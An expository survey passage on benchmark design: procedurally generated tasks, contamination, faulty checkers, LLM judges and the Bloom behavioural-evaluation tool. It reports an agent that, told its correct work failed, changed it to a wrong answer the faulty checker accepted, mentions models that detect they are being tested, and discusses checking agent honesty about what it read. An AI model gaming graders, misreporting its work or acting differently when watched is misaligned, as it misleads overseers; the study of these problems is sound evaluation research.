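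Generators with a difficulty setting are especially useful. If all eight responses are right, or all are wrong, the training software can't use the rewards to determine which responses to prefer. Zeng and colleagues therefore start each environment at its easiest level and add a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the current hardest level. In a sorting task, a higher level means a longer list.

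*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with verifiers for both training and testing, covering tasks from algebra and geometry to logic puzzles and games. Other researchers soon used them for training. For example, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) tests a new training method on five of the tasks. *TRON* (2026) lists several similar collections and adds 520 environments with images, while *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses generated tasks as worked examples for a model to imitate. A model may therefore have been trained on public generators even if nobody was trying to raise its score on a particular test.

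### How far the practice carries over

This question also arises in reinforcement learning. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels come from a generator. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

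In a second experiment, the agents always met the levels in the same order during training. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Procgen shows that fresh draws are valuable but not enough. Testing on new levels exposed agents that had memorized a few levels. But a developer with the generator can easily produce 10,000 levels, and an agent trained on those will do about as well on new levels of the same game as on the training levels. Its score is little evidence of how well it would play a game outside Procgen's sixteen.

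Studies of language models have tested larger changes. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, the code of a function on strings of digits and an output. The model had to find two inputs that produce that output. It trained on 18 functions, and the test used six others:

| Change from training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
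| New functions, with the same output lengths and number of answers | About 90% |
| Three to six answers required instead of two | Above 80% |
| New functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length | 6% |

The model's method also changed. It worked backward through the function in 85% of its responses on the first test, but in fewer than half on the three hardest of the five tests. In the rest, it guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space. Training on an equal mix of these functions and others with only one possible input for each output made the model much better at the harder tests, even though the added functions resembled those tests less than the original ones did.

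A new family is therefore not always a bigger change than a new difficulty level. The six new functions resembled the old ones closely enough that the same method worked. By contrast, *ClassicLogic* (2026) reports that three kinds of model trained on easy and moderate puzzles solved fewer than 25% of the hard puzzles from the same four games. The hard puzzles required combinations of strategies that did not appear in training.

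Zeng and colleagues found that four models did better on unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. The researchers set aside 50 of their 400 environments for testing and trained the models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. One environment can produce unlimited questions, so the number of questions alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of tasks and tested it on others. Its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% after training on algorithmic tasks, but its score on visual pattern puzzles fell slightly after training on algebra or games. Training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems raised the same model's score on the MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 58.2%. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.1 points on MATH from similar training, and both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, and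 all three of these gains are small enough to be chance.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Witness*. In their puzzle games, a model has to draw a path across a grid and work out the rules from failed attempts. They published 22 games for training and kept 17 with different rules private. The score compares the model's number of moves with that of human players, and a model as efficient as the humans would score about 100. Training raised the score of a model with 27 billion parameters from 2.1 to 5.4 on the private games, and raised its scores on four outside benchmarks by an average of 4.1 points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.2). A smaller model did not improve.

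These gains suggest that models can learn something general from generated puzzles. But a score of 5.4 is still very low, and the best of the 18 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 36.4 without this training. A developer would gain far more by training a model on the puzzle families in the test.

### BeyondBench's claim to resist contamination

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 101 models on *BeyondBench*, a public suite of 44 tasks, including sorting, number sequences, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. (This Srivastava is not the author of Functional MATH.) The researchers argue that contamination is negligible because each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, while a training set has fewer than 10¹² entries. On those figures, the chance that any one test question appears in the training data is below 1 in 1,000.

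That bound is weaker than it looks. It allows about one overlap in a test of 1,000 questions, though a single leaked question would change the score by at most 0.1 points. A more serious problem is that the count of 10¹⁵ includes the possible random seeds, and many seeds can produce the same question. By that count, even the apples family would qualify, though it has only about 1.8 million questions. Another task is to place *n* queens on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another, with *n* from 4 to 12. Unless the generator adds starting constraints, this gives only nine questions.

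The published tests also all use random seed 42, so anyone who runs the public code with that seed and the same settings should get the test questions and answers. A large family offers no protection against a developer who does this.

Still, some evidence suggests that the answers were not circulating when the tests took place. With web search, GPT-5's score rose from 72.1% to 89.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 50.3% to 51.8% on BeyondBench's hard tasks.

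Srivastava and colleagues then deliberately trained five models on 66,000 questions drawn with random seed 123 and tested the models on the questions from seed 42. The table compares one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, with a model from the same series that is about ten times as large but wasn't trained on the 66,000 questions.

| Tasks | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Qwen2.5-72B, untrained |
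|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.6% | 89.2% | 80.5% |
| Medium | 30.3% | 68.4% | 46.2% |
| Hard | 16.4% | 28.6% | 33.4% |
| Overall, as published | 36.1% | 57.4% | 53.4% |

(The three scores after training average 62.1%, not 57.4%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the small model overtakes the large one on either figure.)

Srivastava and colleagues present this as evidence of resistance. When they trained the same model directly on the test questions of two fixed lists, it reached 99.1% on GSM8K and 97.8% on MATH. Practice on BeyondBench brought it to only 57.4%, but that was a gain of 21 points, more than the 16 points that training on the answers added on GSM8K, where the model had less room to improve. The experiment shows that fresh draws prevent a model from getting a near-perfect score by memorizing answers, but a developer can still raise the score a great deal by training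 on the generator.

They also argue that the hard tasks will stay hard because they are NP-complete, meaning roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. This matters less for small problems. One hard task asks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions, and with at most eight variables there are only 256 combinations to try. Srivastava and colleagues also mention a ceiling of about 40% to 45% on hard tasks after training, but their own results contradict it, with GPT-OSS-20B rising from 52.1% to 66.8%.

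### When is practice on the procedure fair?

BeyondBench claims protection only against memorized instances, and it treats learning a solution method from similar problems as the ability the test is meant to measure. This is reasonable, because a child who practices multiplication before a multiplication test isn't cheating. If a company needs a model that sorts lists reliably, it doesn't matter whether the model learned to sort from the benchmark's own generator.

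The reply is weaker when people use the score to judge ability beyond the tested tasks. Srivastava and colleagues describe their results as evidence about reasoning in general. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the larger one on these tasks, but they did not test whether it also reasoned better on tasks it had not practiced. A reader could rely on the new ranking to choose a model for sorting and Sudoku, but not for unfamiliar problems.

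It also fails for contest problems such as AIME's, which are meant to test whether a contestant can find a method. A model trained on the triangle family no longer has to find one. Training on the programs also affects VeRA's main use, in which Cheng and colleagues take a drop in score from original to redrawn problems as a sign of familiarity. If a future model has trained on the published specifications, it will do well on both versions and show little or no drop, so it will appear unfamiliar with the problems even though it has prepared for them thoroughly.

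Testers who can train the models themselves could give every model the same practice before comparing them. In the BeyondBench experiment, all five models improved by 12 to 22 points, and their ranking stayed the same. Equal practice removes most of the advantage of earlier practice, but it requires access to the models' parameters, which the leading companies don't provide.

### Holding out draws and holding out families

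Cheng and colleagues expect people to train on specifications and suggest two ways to hold out test material. One is to reserve sampling indices, so the model trains on some draws from a family and is tested on others. This measures whether it can apply a computation it has practiced to new values. The other is to reserve whole families, so the test also requires computations the model has not practiced. A report should state which it used, because a high score means something different in each case.

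Two indices can produce the same question, so reserving indices for testing doesn't guarantee that the test questions are new. If all 3,420 assignments in the family with rows of objects were equally likely, 10,000 training draws would cover about 95% of them, and the model would already have seen almost every question in a test on reserved indices. The makers should instead reserve particular assignments and remove them from the training draws.

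A family of specifications from the same source problem should all go on the same side of the split, because practice on one may help with the others. Ning and colleagues go further by dividing their public validation games into two groups. Four combine rules from the training games in new ways, and four use rules that appear nowhere in training. A model that improved only on the first group would have learned to recombine familiar rules but not to discover new ones.

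### What each defense costs

Reserving public draws or families for testing works only if developers cooperate, because anyone can run the programs. Other defenses rely on secrecy or disclosure, but each still leaves developers some way to prepare.

| Defense | What a developer can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve sampling indices | Practice on other draws from the same families | Almost none |
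| Reserve whole families | Practice on similar families | More specifications to write and audit |
| Keep the test's input ranges secret | Practice on much wider ranges | Outsiders can't check the extreme values |
| Keep the generators private and publish their hashes | Save the questions when the test takes place | No outside audit until release, then new generators |
| Disclose training exposure | Leave something out | Readers have to trust the developer |

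Secret input ranges are probably the weakest of these. If the published family has 2 to 20 rows and the test uses 40 to 60, a developer can train on 2 to 1,000. A lower score would also be hard to interpret, since larger numbers make the multiplication harder even for a model that knows the method. The secret range might cause errors too, for instance by including values that break the template or the answer program.

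Private generators offer more protection. The makers commit to the code before the test, as they would to a random seed, and reveal it afterward. Developers can't practice on the families beforehand, and the makers can't change the programs after seeing the results. But when a company runs a model on its own servers, the tester has to send it the questions. The company could save them, and a few dozen may be enough to work out the rest of a simple family. The makers therefore need a supply of new families to replace those that have been used. At VeRA's price of about $11 per AIME problem, 100 new specifications would cost about $1,100, plus the experts' time to check them.

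Disclosure takes the least effort, and a specification suite allows it to be unusually precise, because a developer can list the families, versions and sampling indices used in training and the number of questions from each. Outsiders usually can't verify the list because they don't have the training data. Even an honest developer may miss something, for example if a purchased dataset includes questions from a public generator. Still, a signed statement that a model did not train on a suite would give critics a specific claim to test, and the company would risk its reputation if the claim proved false.

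### Secrecy also keeps critics out

Hiding a generator from developers also hides it from critics. This is a serious loss, because many of the faults outsiders find are visible only in the code or in a large number of questions. VeRA's experts initially accepted only about three-quarters of the hardened questions. If a private suite had been released in that state, models would have lost points for correct answers, and nobody outside could have shown why.

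Ning and colleagues try to make up for this with their own checks. For each generated rule, their system writes two separate programs from the same description and compares them on test boards. It rejects the rule if the programs still disagree after several rounds of repair. A language model then plays the finished game without knowing the rule, and people who had not seen the rules solved every level in the validation and test sets. Outsiders can also inspect the 18 public games from the same system, 14 for training and four for validation. But they still can't tell whether a particular private game has a fault, and 18 games are too few to establish a low error rate.

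A trusted auditor could read the private programs in the meantime, much as independent auditors check database results. The auditor could write a second set of answer programs, try extreme values and publish the number of faults without revealing the questions. But one auditor will miss faults that a large group of critics would find, so the makers should still release everything later. If critics then find a wrong label, testers can regrade the responses they saved. The release date matters because testers may record many scores on a suite that stays private for years before anyone discovers its faults.

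Makers can also use a partial release to measure how much training on the published programs helps a model. Suppose they write 200 families, publish 100 chosen at random and keep the rest private. The two halves should be about equally difficult, so a model that later does much better on the public half has probably trained on it, or on something very similar. The comparison is fairly rough. If a model's scores vary between families with a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 5.7 points, and an advantage of less than about 11 points could be chance. Makers could test a model trained before the release to see whether one half happened to be easier. Critics would have 100 complete programs to examine, and the auditor could check the other 100 for the types of mistake they found.

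## Which abilities are hard to test this way?

A specification suite needs a program that can tell a right response from a wrong one. Sometimes the program computes the answer from the values in the question, as 6Rr does for the triangle. For other tasks, it only has to check the response. Suppose a generator multiplies the primes 89 and 97 and produces a question asking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633. The checker multiplies the two numbers in the response and doesn't need to factor 8,633. A solution is certain to exist because the generator started from one.

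Cheng and colleagues state a stricter form of this condition, requiring the answer to be a computable function of structured inputs, such as the values in the slots. Besides contest mathematics, they expect the format to work for questions about what code does, logic puzzles, quantitative science, and planning tasks where a program can check the plan. Conceptual multiple-choice questions, common sense, and proofs need labels from another source.

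| Kind of task | What a program can decide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical mathematics | Whether the final answer is right | A right answer from faulty reasoning |
| Puzzles and planning | Whether a solution obeys the rules | Whether a better solution exists |
| Code judged by tests | Whether the code works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether people can maintain the code |
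| Agents judged by the final state of a system | Whether records and files have the right contents | Harmful steps along the way, or an unexpected but valid result |
| Formal proofs | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Expert multiple choice | Whether the response matches the label | Whether the label is right |
| Open-ended conduct, such as honesty | Very little | Most of what matters |

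Which abilities are hard to test depends on how the benchmark's makers pose the question. A program can instantly check that a delivery route visits every address, but it may have to solve the whole problem to confirm that no shorter route exists. The makers can avoid this by asking for any route below a stated length. A program can also check a proof if the model writes it in a formal language such as Lean, but not if it writes it in English.

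### Expert questions without an answer program

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Cheng and colleagues produced 871 variants of these questions and had language models validate the answers, since no program could compute them. Their 16 models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. They report this result separately from their main evidence and do not use it as a control for familiarity.

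That caution is justified, because several effects could have canceled each other out. Wrong labels lower scores, while validation by models may raise them by removing questions that models find hard. If familiarity had added three points to the original scores and validation had added three points to the variant scores, the average would not have changed. MiniMax M2, which lost the most on both AIME years, also lost the most here, but only 2.3 points.

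In a separate study, Cheng and colleagues measured how well models judge answers. They collected 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems, with one correct answer and two or three wrong ones for each problem. A single judge, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, accepted or rejected each answer. They compared this judge with a debate among five copies of the same model, each with different instructions. One copy checked the algebra, one checked whether the theorems applied, one solved the problem independently, one checked boundary cases, and one tested the answer numerically.

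In each round, the copies saw the votes and the unresolved objections, and each had to answer an opposing claim and run a new check. The debate lasted up to five rounds, and the system accepted an answer if at least three copies found that the evidence supported it. The table shows averages over three runs. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct.

| | Single judge | Debate |
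|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 58 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with no misjudged answer, out of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Model calls per answer | 1 | Up to 25 |

The single judge classified 73% of the answers correctly, barely more than the 70% it would have got by rejecting them all. The debate did much better, but the extra calls may explain part of the gain. A vote among 25 separate judgments would have been a useful comparison.

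Precision also depends on how many of the proposed answers are right. Here, 30% were. If 75% had been right, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 90% for the single judge and 99% for the debate.

Even the debate rejected 21 of the 58 correct answers, partly because the hardest solutions were difficult to check. A benchmark that relied on debate for labels would probably lose some of its best questions. It would also need a new debate for every question, unlike a suite with answer programs.

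### Checkers that reject good work

Tests of agents often check the final state of a system, such as whether a customer's record has the right address. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well checkers, the programs that do this, work when the data change. Their 97 tasks use copies of four web services, including the project tracker Linear and the file-storage service Box. For 48 of them, they had language models write checkers, froze the code, and then changed the starting data but not the instruction.

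In one task about a community garden, the agent has to assign Plot B3 to Rashida and make other changes without altering the plot's status. The status was Active when DeepSeek's Pro model wrote two checkers for the task. One checker required the final status to be Active. When the researchers changed the starting status to Dormant, this checker rejected work that correctly left the plot Dormant and accepted work that wrongly made it Active. The other checker compared the status before and after and was right in both cases.

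The two rules give the same result whenever the plot starts as Active, so tests on the original data can't distinguish them. A program that returns 36R for the triangle also treats a value that should vary as a constant.

DeepSeek's Flash and Pro models each wrote 96 checkers from the original data. After the change, 82 of Flash's and 79 of Pro's classified every test outcome correctly. Both models ran with their reasoning mode turned off, so different settings might improve these figures.

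A wrong verdict can also spoil good work if the agent learns of it. In another task, a checker rejected a correct assignment of issues to the current Backend team. The agent, told only that its work had not passed, moved two issues to the old team, and the checker accepted the result. Ning and colleagues compared 44 pairings of an agent with a checker, each starting from two saved points in the work. The agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of the 33 pairings where the checker had made no errors in tests on the new data, but in only 1 of the 11 where it had made an error.

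Ning and colleagues examined 149 wrong rejections by 22 checkers and found that most had mundane causes. The way the checker represented or identified data caused 109 of them, overlooking a permitted alternative caused eight, and requiring an exact match caused seven. Small edits corrected all 149 verdicts, and the edited checkers still rejected all 18 wrong outcomes available for testing. But the editors knew which cases to fix, so the edits may work less well on new cases.

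A language model used as a judge tends to make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong outcomes. Ning and colleagues compared the two methods on 36 tasks, using failures that involved collections of items, such as all the files of a certain type. Flash's checkers accepted 77.8% of the correct outcomes and 3.5% of the wrong ones. When Flash judged each outcome itself, it accepted 98.6% of the correct outcomes but also 31.7% of the wrong ones. The judge did better than the checkers on states that agents had actually produced, with an average accuracy over correct and wrong outcomes of 99.0%, compared with 92.1%. But a typical judgment took about 21 seconds, while a checker took just over half a second.

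In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar strictness in a wider comparison. They asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 agent tasks, then ran the checkers on solutions the models had not seen. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid solutions but rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. On average, they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they only had to inspect the functions an agent had called, 40.2% when they had to inspect changes to code, and 27.7% when they had to inspect the state of a system.

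One checker that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a banking task omitted a harmless lookup from its list of permitted operations. All nine valid solutions used that lookup, so the checker rejected them all. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, between 88% and 96% of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or not. Benchmark developers could catch these checkers by running each one on a solution known to be correct, much as VeRA runs an equivalent specification on its source problem. This test would still miss checkers that accept the known solution but reject valid alternatives.

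People write faulty checkers too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the original checkers were defective. In 35 of the 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases the checker had rejected good work, and in the other seven the task was broken. The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) likewise covers task setup and outcome grading as separate requirements.

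The type of check seems to matter. Dong and colleagues reviewed runs that two benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that WebArena, which matches answers, web addresses and page contents, had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs. They found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, which checks particular fields in business records, although one case was unclear. With so few runs, WorkArena's error rate on failures could still be as high as about 12%. Because they reviewed only failures, they could not tell how often the benchmarks had accepted bad work.

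### Honesty and other conduct

Safety researchers want to know whether a model flatters its users, deceives them or resists being shut down. A program can't easily grade such conduct, because the same words may be honest in one conversation and misleading in another. Anthropic's tool Bloom uses language models for this instead. According to Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, a researcher writes a configuration file that describes the behavior, with example transcripts if available. The tool then works in four stages:

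1. A model reads the description and works out what to look for.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring out the behavior.
3. It plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears.

The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. In a test of whether a model encourages delusions, the simulated user might claim to communicate telepathically with a pet.

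Bloom has some parts of a specification suite but lacks the two that make VeRA's questions repeatable and their labels computable.

| Part of a specification suite | Counterpart in Bloom |
|---|---|
| Written specification | The configuration file, which researchers should cite with every result |
| Generator | A language model that invents scenarios |
| Random seed that fixes the questions | None, because the same file gives different scenarios on each run |
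| Answer program or checker | None, because a language model scores the transcripts |
| Test against a known answer | A comparison with models instructed to show the behavior |
| Audit records | Transcripts that people can read and score again |

Gupta and colleagues call the configuration file a "seed", but it is unrelated to a random seed. Researchers can make Bloom use fixed prompts for conversations with a single question and response. Every model then gets the same questions, but the results still depend on the judge.

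Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models instructed to behave in ten peculiar ways, such as flattering the user or defending the moral worth of objects. For nine of the ten behaviors, Bloom clearly distinguished the instructed models from the same models without the instruction. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect large differences, but it does not show that a reported rate of, say, 30% is accurate.

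Anthropic's team also scored 40 transcripts by hand. It reports a rank correlation with these scores, where 1 means the same order, of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 as judge and only 0.47 for GPT-5. The comparison probably favors Claude, because the team had refined its prompts using the mistakes of Claude models. With 40 transcripts, the correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The transcripts also cover 12 behaviors, and about three each is too few to validate the judge for any one of them.

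The choice of model to play the user also affects scores. One of the ten instructed models became more and more cheerful during a conversation. It scored about six points above the ordinary model when Opus 4.1 played the user, but only one point above it when GPT-5 did. A Bloom result therefore depends on the exact models that ran the test, and nobody can repeat it once their developers retire them. Opus 4.1 also ran every stage of Anthropic's comparison of 16 models, in which Claude models did best overall. Repeating the comparison with another company's model running every stage would show whether the use of Opus 4.1 affected the ranking.

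Gupta and colleagues warn against using Bloom to decide whether a mathematical answer is right or a program works, which are the questions that checkers and answer programs handle best. They also note that simulated tools have no real consequences, and that some models can detect that they are being tested.

### Are checkable tasks the ones that matter?

A suite limited to what programs can label may leave out the abilities people most want to know about. Even in mathematics, hardening made AMO-Bench's olympiad problems easier. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because every label must be computed, which pushes such problems toward values that allow a search through all the cases.

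Generated software faults raise a similar doubt. A language model can easily replace *and* with *or*, but a real fault may come from a programmer who misunderstood what the customer wanted. Ebrahim does not claim that BenchCraft's faults are equivalent to real ones. A direct test would run the same repair tools on both kinds of fault and check whether the tools rank in the same order.

Checkable tasks may also make AI progress look faster than it is overall. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these areas, which suit reinforcement learning because programs can easily check the answers. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

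Even when a task is real, its check can cover too little. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of public software projects to review 296 AI-written changes to their code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Some rejected changes had poor style, but others did not solve the problem or broke other code.

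The models were from 2024 and 2025, and unlike most human programmers, they had only one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. But the result does show that a change can pass the tests without being acceptable.

Using real tasks does not remove the problem and can make the labels worse. OpenAI attributes many of the faults in SWE-bench Pro to the origin of its material. Programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. They also settled details in long discussions, so the final problem description may be incomplete. In a generated task, the makers choose the bug and specify what counts as a repair. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it may be a weaker measure of performance on ordinary work.

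### Making part of a task checkable

Makers don't have to choose only tasks that a program can grade completely. The instruction for the community garden, for example, splits into four conditions that a program can check by comparing records:

- a new issue exists with the stated title and description;
- Plot A7 belongs to Ines and is Active;
- Plot B3 belongs to Rashida and has the same status as before;
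- Plot C1 is Dormant and belongs to nobody.

A generator could vary the names, plots and statuses, and the checker could report which condition failed. This works because the instruction gives the exact description to use for the new issue. If the agent were told to write a clear and helpful description instead, the checker could confirm little more than that the agent had written something.

The four conditions also ignore side effects, so an agent could satisfy them all and still delete Plot D4. The checker could require everything else to stay the same, but that may be too strict. In AgentProofBench, nine of the 149 wrong rejections came from demands to preserve something the instruction hadn't mentioned. A program can't decide which other changes are acceptable, so the benchmark's makers have to.

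Some aspects of honesty can be checked in the same way. Suppose an agent has to summarize ten reports, but the generator has removed one. The agent must also state on a form how many reports it read. An honest answer cannot be more than nine, so the program can flag any higher number. The generator can vary the number of reports and which ones are missing from task to task.

However, the form includes a direct question, and an agent might answer it honestly but never mention the missing report in its summary. Detecting that omission requires reading the summary, which a language model could do. The makers could estimate that model's error rate by testing it on summaries written to mention or conceal the missing report, but the estimate wouldn't cover subtler forms of deception.

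Benchmark makers should report the automatically checked parts separately from the judged parts, and can have people review a random sample of the work that passes the automatic checks. Suppose 60% of an agent's code changes pass their tests, and maintainers accept half of a random sample of 100 of those. An estimated 30% of all the changes are then acceptable. The sampling adds a standard error of about three points, small enough to show that the test score alone was far too high.
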